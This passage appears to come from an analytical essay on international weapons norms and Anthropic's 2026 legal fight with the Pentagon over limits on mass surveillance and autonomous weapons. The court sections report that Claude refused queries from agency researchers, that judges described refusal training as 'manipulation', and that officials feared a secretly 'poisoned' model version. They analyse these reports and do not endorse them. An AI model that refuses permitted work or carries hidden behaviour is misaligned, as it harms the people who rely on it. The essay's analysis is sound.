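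Tannenwald thinks that Richard Nixon probably did not consider nuclear use wrong, but that others' opposition constrained him. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger drew up a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly with nuclear strikes on supply routes, and Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests. The protesters opposed the whole war, though, so the episode is better evidence for the power of public opinion than for a nuclear norm. Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis. In the 1991 Gulf War, top officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons, but they had enough conventional force to win without them. Tannenwald claims only that the nuclear taboo is a necessary part of explaining why nuclear weapons were not used, and the Vietnam records support that claim.

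Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes the taboo on using nuclear weapons largely to anti-nuclear campaigners, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons, who pressed for it against American resistance. In the 1950s the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected small nuclear weapons to gain "conventional" status. Military thinkers had traditionally held that the morality of a weapon depends on how people use it, but the view prevailed that any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong, however small the weapon.

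### What the public would accept

If there is a nuclear taboo, ordinary citizens should recoil from the use of nuclear weapons. Polls suggest that Americans' distaste for the 1945 atomic bombings has grown. In 1945, 85% approved of them, while Pew Research Center (2025) found that 35% thought them justified, 31% did not and a third were unsure. But respondents did not have to choose between dropping the bomb and losing American soldiers.

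In a survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told several hundred American adults that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and varied how likely a conventional strike was to destroy it. When conventional and nuclear strikes were equally likely to succeed, roughly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies. That reason is prudential, but it implies that they thought there was a rule worth preserving.

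*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a mock news story about a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship (Stanford News, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017). In the story, the president could either send troops to Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city. Sagan and Valentino report in their contribution to *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. In a separate group, which read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67% preferred the air strike. When the nuclear death toll rose to 2 million, almost half still preferred the strike and 59% said they would approve of it (Washington Monthly,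 *Nuclear Testing*).

The gap between 56% and 67% suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons as such. The norm against deliberately killing civilians was weaker, since a clear majority set it aside in both versions. Tannenwald had suggested that the two might be connected, because the nuclear taboo marks out one class of weapon as unacceptable and may thereby draw attention away from what conventional weapons do.

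Later experiments found that the answers are less stable than these percentages suggest. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). In an account reprinted by Iran Daily, they wrote that support fell dramatically when they changed the question format even slightly, especially when they prompted people to think about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. The prompted version is arguably more realistic, because a president would hear from lawyers before ordering such a strike, but a president would also hear about soldiers dying every day. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the Iran scenario. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear use, and that much depends on context and individual temperament.

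Foreign opinion may also restrain leaders less than Truman's advisers feared. Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction in a 1950 American policy paper that people in allied countries would doubt the justice of a nuclear war more than Americans would. He tested this by surveying people in the United States and India about imagined nuclear attacks, varying which country carried them out. He reports in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents approved when an allied or partner country used the weapon, and that support was no lower than when their own country did. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons.

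Survey respondents don't make launch decisions, and some evidence suggests that people closer to power are more cautious. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) finds that officials and experts who played Cold War wargames were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. During the recent war with Iran, the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* found that 55% of Americans called it morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems that mostly serve civilians. Respondents to that poll did not have to weigh American soldiers' lives against Iranian ones. The two survey results are compatible if many people support the norm until they learn that following it would mean more American soldiers' deaths.

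### Chemical weapons

At The Hague in 1899, several governments agreed not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany evaded the wording at Ypres in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders instead of shells, and gas injured or killed more than a million people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate if attacked with gas, so in practice the treaty banned only first use.

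Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield. Deterrence explains much of this restraint. Italy had gassed Ethiopians and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Soldiers also disliked gas because it depended on the wind and did little harm to troops with masks.

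In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that these explanations don't show why armies treated gas differently from other weapons that had once seemed outrageous. Submarines and bombers provoked similar protests but became ordinary weapons. Price thinks the early ban helped make gas a mark of uncivilised warfare. Armies then neglected to train and equip themselves for it, so the norm was partly why gas was of little use when war came.

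The Pacific war is a better test than the war in Europe of whether fear of retaliation or a norm kept states from using gas. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American cities, and its soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels where gas would have been effective. Some American planners recommended using it on Iwo Jima. Franklin Roosevelt, who had publicly renounced first use in 1943, did not allow it, although the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. The case supports Price's emphasis on the norm, but it rests heavily on one president. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Jeffrey Legro compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, and found that each military's own doctrine and habits predicted restraint better than the strength of the international norm.

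Syria's civil war showed that a government may use gas when it finds it useful and faces no retaliation in kind. Sarin and chlorine are heavier than air, so they sink into the basements where people shelter from shelling. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's estimate. After the United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped broker a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that also bans possession, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators nevertheless found Syrian forces responsible for later attacks with both sarin and chlorine. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018.

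The norm against chemical weapons did not stop Bashar al-Assad's government, which denied every attack, from using them. It did affect how other states responded. Ordinary bombs and shells killed far more Syrians without provoking air strikes or a disarmament deal, and the amount of suffering alone can't easily explain that difference. The continuing use of chlorine exposed a weakness in the design of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every country needs chlorine to purify water, so the Convention forbids only its use as a weapon, and inspectors who could remove Syria's sarin had to leave its chlorine.

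### Anti-personnel mines and the spread of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a successful norm. First, committed individuals and organisations, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. Other states then follow in a "cascade", often because they want to be accepted among respectable states. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this usually began once about a third of states had adopted the norm, provided these included the states whose absence would defeat its purpose. In the last stage, people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it.

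Campaigners and the Red Cross publicised the injuries that anti-personnel mines caused to farmers and children long after wars ended, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban without waiting for the great powers. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa Convention that December. The convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and they have since destroyed more than 55 million.

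The rival explanation is that the states that joined the mine ban treaty gave up a weapon they hardly needed. A 1996 study for the Red Cross argued that mines seldom made much difference in battle, and few European governments then expected a land invasion. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas never joined. The United States didn't join either, but it is not known to have laid anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one incident in Afghanistan. That may be partly because mines were of little use, but Washington also brought its declared policy close to the treaty's terms under two presidents, which a government indifferent to the norm had no reason to do.

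Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the Ottawa Convention's ban on anti-personnel mines. Russian forces laid mines on a vast scale, and European armies began to see minefields as a way for a small army to slow a large one. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the convention, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty does not allow Ukraine to leave during the war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead.

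These governments left because the threat had grown, as the rival explanation predicts, and not because the norm's wording had changed or they had learned that mines were harmless to civilians. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, and its foreign minister warned that leaving would weaken the stigma everywhere. Norway's short Arctic border may be easier to defend without mines, so the comparison is imperfect. The five that left followed the treaty's exit procedure and explained themselves publicly, but their commitment turned out to depend on circumstances, much like the truces that Rawls contrasted with an overlapping consensus.

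### Treaties without retaliation, and selective shaming

A state that gasses enemy soldiers may have its own soldiers gassed in return. The threat of retaliation doesn't protect people from their own government, so human rights treaties are a closer comparison than weapons norms for a rule against profiling a city's residents.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. After controlling for other differences between countries, she found little sign that ratifying a treaty improved a government's conduct, and in some areas ratifiers did worse than expected. She argues that a government earns praise when it ratifies but faces few consequences for breaking its promise because monitoring is weak, so ratification can relieve the pressure for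 reform. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), Sweijs and Romansky call this behaviour "norm signalling".

Beth Simmons replied in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that averages across all countries hide where treaties work. A treaty gives people inside a country a law to cite in court and a promise to hold their government to. Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that fell between stable democracies, where people may not need the treaty, and harsh dictatorships, where they can't use it. People in these countries had both a reason to organise and some chance of success.

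Part of the dispute may come from the data. Human rights monitors have become more thorough and more demanding, so the same conduct can earn a worse score than it would have decades ago. When Christopher Fariss corrected for this in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), states that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture tended to have better records. This undermines the suggestion that ratification makes things worse, though it doesn't prove that the treaty caused the better records. Simmons's account is more convincing, but it depends on victims knowing what their government did and courts being willing to hear them. People who are profiled in secret don't know it happened, and often can't get a court to hear them either.

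Outsiders can also shame a government, but they do so selectively. In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied a UN procedure in which states review one another's human rights records. States criticized their strategic partners less harshly than others, yet governments were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from a state with weaker ties. Terman and Joshua Byun found in 2022 that the subject of the criticism also varied. Rivals faced more accusations that challenged their right to rule, while friends were criticized on safer topics. A government is therefore often least inclined to heed the states most willing to condemn it. Western governments were similarly selective in the 1980s, when they responded mildly to Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops because they did not want Iran to win. Such selectivity makes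 it easier for an accused government to dismiss even a true accusation as biased.

### Why these conditions are hard to meet for AI

Sweijs and Romansky argue that a norm is more likely to spread if states can accept it given their interests, verify that others comply, and enforce it. The weapons norms met these conditions unevenly. They worked best when the prohibition was clear to anyone, violations left physical evidence, and militaries either gave up little by complying or risked retaliation if they didn't. Organised campaigners also kept pressing the issue with governments that would have preferred to drop it.

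AI has no threshold as obvious as a nuclear explosion. One difficulty in the international talks on autonomous weapons is that a missile strike an officer approved after two seconds causes damage that looks the same as if the software had fired by itself. Whether a drone needs human approval may also depend on a software setting that its operator can change after an inspector leaves. Sweijs and Romansky suggest that inspectors could examine the technical characteristics of AI systems, but few armies will show a rival the software that guides their weapons. Investigators in Syria could test blood and soil for sarin, but when a model wrongly places someone on a target list, there is no comparable trace of how the decision was made.

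Governments could give up mines because they had other ways to defend their borders or did not expect to have to defend them. They will not give up general-purpose AI models, so AI norms have to forbid particular uses, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chlorine. Such norms depend on the older idea that a weapon's morality depends on how people use it. The nuclear taboo succeeded because people rejected that idea for nuclear weapons. A few uses of AI may still be distinct enough for a simple rule. One is letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, which the American and Chinese presidents jointly rejected in 2024, but other governments would struggle to verify compliance even with that rule.

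If an AI company runs the model on its own computers, though, its records could reveal a forbidden use that no inspector would find, unless the company has agreed not to check them.

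## Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon

Anthropic had no such records of what the American military did with Claude. The Pentagon ran the models on systems that the company could not see into, and Anthropic could not alter them or switch them off once they were there. It did have a usage policy, and early in 2026 the government tried to cut the company off from federal business for refusing to delete two of the policy's clauses.

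### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting for classified work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one, and let them analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But the policy had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and the use of fully autonomous weapons, which the court calls lethal autonomous warfare.

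These limits are more definite than a call for AI to respect human dignity, but less definite than the draft framework's rule on bulk data. An agency that scored every adult in a city would break the surveillance limit on any ordinary reading. If it scored only people who had travelled to a certain country, it could argue that this was not "mass" surveillance. A drone that picks out and kills people by itself breaks the weapons limit, but people could dispute whether the limit covers a drone whose operator approves each target in two seconds. The surveillance limit also protects only Americans, so a Canadian has little reason to regard it as a norm she shares. Because both limits existed only in the contract, the Pentagon would have been the first to interpret them in any case that arose, and perhaps the only party to know of a breach.

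### Demand, refusal and exclusion

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the Pentagon use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the secretary of defense), ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and newspapers began to report the dispute.

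Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

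Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government had never applied the supply chain label to an American company, and that the two threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that Claude can be both, because an army is most vulnerable to a supplier it cannot do without.

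On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and announced that every federal agency must stop using its products. Hegseth then posted that no contractor or supplier of the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he issued formal designations under two statutes, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they never reached one. Anthropic filed suits in California and Washington on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

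### The case for a supplier's refusal

A company can normally decide what it will sell and on what terms, even to a government. Several drug makers refuse to sell American prisons anaesthetics for executions, even though these are lawful in many states. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

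He also argued that Anthropic knew more about Claude's failures than its customer did. Language models can give wrong or skewed answers, and the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A carmaker that knows a car's brakes fail at high speed would be reckless to sell it for racing, even to an experienced driver. The Pentagon could answer that it tests every model on the intended tasks before approving it, and that its own tests should decide whether the model is reliable enough.

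The argument that the models are unreliable would no longer apply if they became good enough. The objection to surveillance would partly remain, because Anthropic also maintained that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In saying this, Anthropic was judging the law and the people who apply it, as well as its own product.

### The case against a private veto

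Voters can remove a president, and Congress can outlaw a military practice or refuse to pay for it, but nobody elected Amodei. If one supplier may forbid autonomous weapons, another may forbid cyber attacks or the defence of a particular ally, and commanders would have to follow a different set of private rules for each supplier. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. The insults in his post distract from a serious argument about who may decide. Rawls's theory gives that argument some support, since a company that owes nobody public reasons for its usage policy is poorly placed to set rules for the use of force.

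The limits also raised a practical worry. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to them. An officer under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. An exception would have loosened the limits, but granting one during an operation would still have given Anthropic a say in it.

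Government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). If the maker had trained a model to refuse certain orders, they argued, soldiers might discover this only in battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

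Whether Anthropic was declining business or exercising a veto depends largely on how easily the Pentagon could replace it. Hegseth's own remark about having many other suppliers weakens the charge of a veto, but he and Trump both allowed six months for the changeover, during which the military would still have needed Claude. A supplier's refusal is easier to defend before the customer depends on that supplier. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, they would in effect be making policy, an outcome the Pentagon feared and supporters of the limits might welcome.

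### A statute about adversaries

Lin, a Biden appointee, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as covering secret acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and insisting on contract terms, however stubbornly, does not make a supplier an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires, including explaining to Congress why milder measures would not be enough.

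The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To show retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

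Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. A four-page memo by Michael contained the whole official rationale for the designation, and it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. The measures also went far beyond what a fear of sabotage would call for, reaching agencies with no national security role and private business unrelated to the military. A day after the designation, Michael sent an email about being "very close" to a deal with the company he had called hostile, which made the stated fear harder to believe.

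In court the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She also found that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and let it respond first, since the company could easily have corrected the government's mistake about its access to Claude. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

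### A statute about manipulation

The Washington case concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statute refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with "or otherwise manipulate". On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

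According to the National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude, in the plain sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The company's motive did not matter, because the statute addresses what a supplier does to a product's function. This reading makes some sense, because if a model refuses an order in combat, the soldiers who depend on it are in the same danger whether its maker intended sabotage or acted on conscience.

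The majority also deferred heavily to the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused queries from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use.

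Lin had given little weight to what appear to be the same two incidents. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, notes that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

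### Where the rulings conflict

Both courts can be right about what the statutes mean, since the statutes use different words. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Katsas saw no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's views for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his calls for limits. Lin treated the continued negotiation as evidence that officials did not believe their own warnings.

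Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because Hegseth demanded a change to the contract and did not ask Amodei to stop talking. Michael's memo and the breadth of the February orders support Lin's. Most likely, Anthropic's refusal led to the exclusion, and its public criticism helps explain why the punishment was so severe. This fits the difference in what each court reviewed. Lin ruled on the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, while the D.C. Circuit ruled only on a narrower exclusion from military supply.

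They also disagreed over whether the government had to hear from Anthropic before acting. Lin thought it did, relying partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The majority in Anthropic's case thought a hearing afterwards was enough because the matter was urgent, and pointed out that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

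Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list of specific acts as covering only acts of the same kind. Because the statute lists sabotage and maliciously introduced functions, Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive conduct. Otherwise, she warned, the government could call any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that the government disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks about a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection.

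The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work, which in principle would protect the software company. But the majority was easily satisfied on that point too. It accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slower review of each system that used Claude. Henderson's reading gives contractors much more protection. Without it, which companies a secretary designates in the future would depend mostly on his restraint.

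The majority's reading poses a problem for the view, shared by the Federation of American Scientists, that red lines need technical safeguards as well as contractual ones. When the supplier cannot see what the customer does, a limit that exists only in a contract depends on the customer's honesty. Training the model to refuse would remove that dependence, but on Katsas's reading it also gives the government grounds to exclude the supplier.

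### The attempt to reverse the ruling

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

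The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the questions contractors' lawyers have been asking since the ruling. Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear this one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

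For now Anthropic has a victory in California that does not restore its military business. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude and said it could choose another supplier. The litigation concerns how severely the government may treat a supplier that refuses, so even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for, no court will have ordered the Pentagon to observe the two limits.

### Who supported Anthropic, and in what

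The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic in the main round of argument in the D.C. Circuit, and one, by Thayer, for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, Catholic theologians and the Faith Family Technology Network. Former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges, and a group of employees of Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's rivals, also filed briefs. A teachers' union joined a brief with investors.

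People can support a company in court without supporting its usage policy. Technology trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, a fear that even a company willing to sell the Pentagon whatever it wanted could share. Free-speech groups would also defend a company that wanted fewer limits on weapons. The coalition most clearly shared a norm against punishing a supplier for refusing terms and saying why. That norm is also non-sectarian and quite specific, but it does not address whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

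The Catholic theologians came closer to endorsing the limits. In October they again backed Anthropic, alongside the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports arguments that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching and strengthens America's lead in AI. Both arguments favor Anthropic, but someone who supported it to protect America's lead might change sides if the limits began to slow the military down. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank opposed rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world.

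The judges did not divide by party either. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* notes that Trump appointed the two appeal judges in the majority, Katsas and Neomi Rao. The third judge, who dissented, was also a Republican appointee.

### What refusal cost and what it earned

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the $200 million agreement. These estimates were the company's own, though the government offered no evidence against them. More than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with Anthropic, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and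 Drug Administration.

The injunction in California prevented much of the damage. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion it was reviewing, weighing the needs of a military at war against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court accepted Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". Amodei had played down the effect in March, telling customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation applied only to their direct work on Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of them unaffected. Anthropic had reason to minimize the harm when addressing customers and to emphasize it in court, so neither account is the best guide to the actual loss.

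By mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe. Contractors were nevertheless receiving requests to certify that they did not use Claude, and the National Law Review expected some to drop Anthropic's products altogether because they couldn't tell how far the ban reached. A vague ban can therefore drive away customers whom the government has no power to stop from buying a company's products.

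Anthropic also gained from the dispute. It could present itself to customers, employees and investors as a company that had kept its word under threat, and staff at rival companies took its side in court. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Better models also raise a company's valuation, so the figure can't show how much investors cared about the two limits. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence because Anthropic had grown while her injunction was protecting it.

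Michael had accused Anthropic of instrumentalising the negotiations for its own public relations, and the charge has some merit. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in the deal that OpenAI made with the Pentagon hours after the ban as "safety theater". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and had that week dropped an older pledge to pause development. But Amodei refused after Hegseth had told him what the consequences would be, and before any court had offered protection. A company interested only in appearances could have accepted the clause and issued a statement about its values. Anthropic may well have hoped to profit from its principles, but it kept to these two limits when doing so looked expensive.

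### A different supplier

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon abandoned, delayed or redesigned any operation because of the two limits, or that it had wanted to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. Anthropic could not have known about either, and the Pentagon had little reason to disclose it. Before 2026, some officials may have read the contract and decided not to try a forbidden use, but nobody outside the government can check this.

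The government did not entirely stop working with Anthropic either. Officials were willing to keep using its products while denying it the right to set conditions. In April the company began offering agencies a new model, Mythos, to find weaknesses in software. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. The government was also still using Claude Gov, the version built for national security work, when the D.C. Circuit ruled.

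The American government felt obliged to explain why it needed an exception for landmines. Hegseth made no comparable argument that the military needed mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but disputed its right to enforce them. The Pentagon may therefore accept some version of both norms. But a company that gives up a lucrative customer may still fail to help the people its limits are meant to protect if a competitor supplies the same capability and lets the customer's lawyers decide what the law allows.

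## Whether existing law is enough as the common standard

Throughout its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon maintained that existing law is the only standard needed. Elected representatives made that law, and people of every party and faith already live under it. On this view, the law is itself the shared non-sectarian norm, and a supplier that adds its own limits is substituting one company's morality for everyone's rules. Whether existing law is enough depends on what it forbids.

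### The January instruction and the agreements that followed

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order was part of an AI strategy whose section on "responsible AI" had the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One (2026) interpreted this requirement as meaning that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

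OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War hours after Trump's ban on Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract language the company considers relevant, which begins "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". The limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance both refer to rules the government already had. The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". For intelligence work, it cites the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance statutes and a presidential order, and it rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

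The Decoder wrote that "all lawful use" leaves "plenty of wiggle room", and reported that users had pushed Anthropic's app above ChatGPT in Apple's store. On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week only raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

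Google signed its own Pentagon deal in late April. The contract is classified, and its terms are public only through an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Tom's Hardware reports that under the contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". By early May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted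 similar terms, and Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse, according to Fortune (2026).

### What speaks for the law

Statutes are public, they are passed by legislators whom voters can replace, they bind every supplier and agency, and courts can order officials who break them to stop. No usage policy has all of these features. A contract clause that permits "all lawful uses" also changes with the law. If Congress required a warrant for purchased data, every contract with such a clause would immediately become stricter without renegotiation.

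There is also a philosophical argument for using existing law as the common standard. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that legislation deserves respect because people who disagree about justice still need to act together, and majority voting gives each of them an equal say in how. A pacifist and a general can both accept the result of a vote on autonomous weapons without accepting each other's reasons, and whoever loses can campaign to reverse it. Overlapping consensus is more demanding because they would have to agree on the norm itself.

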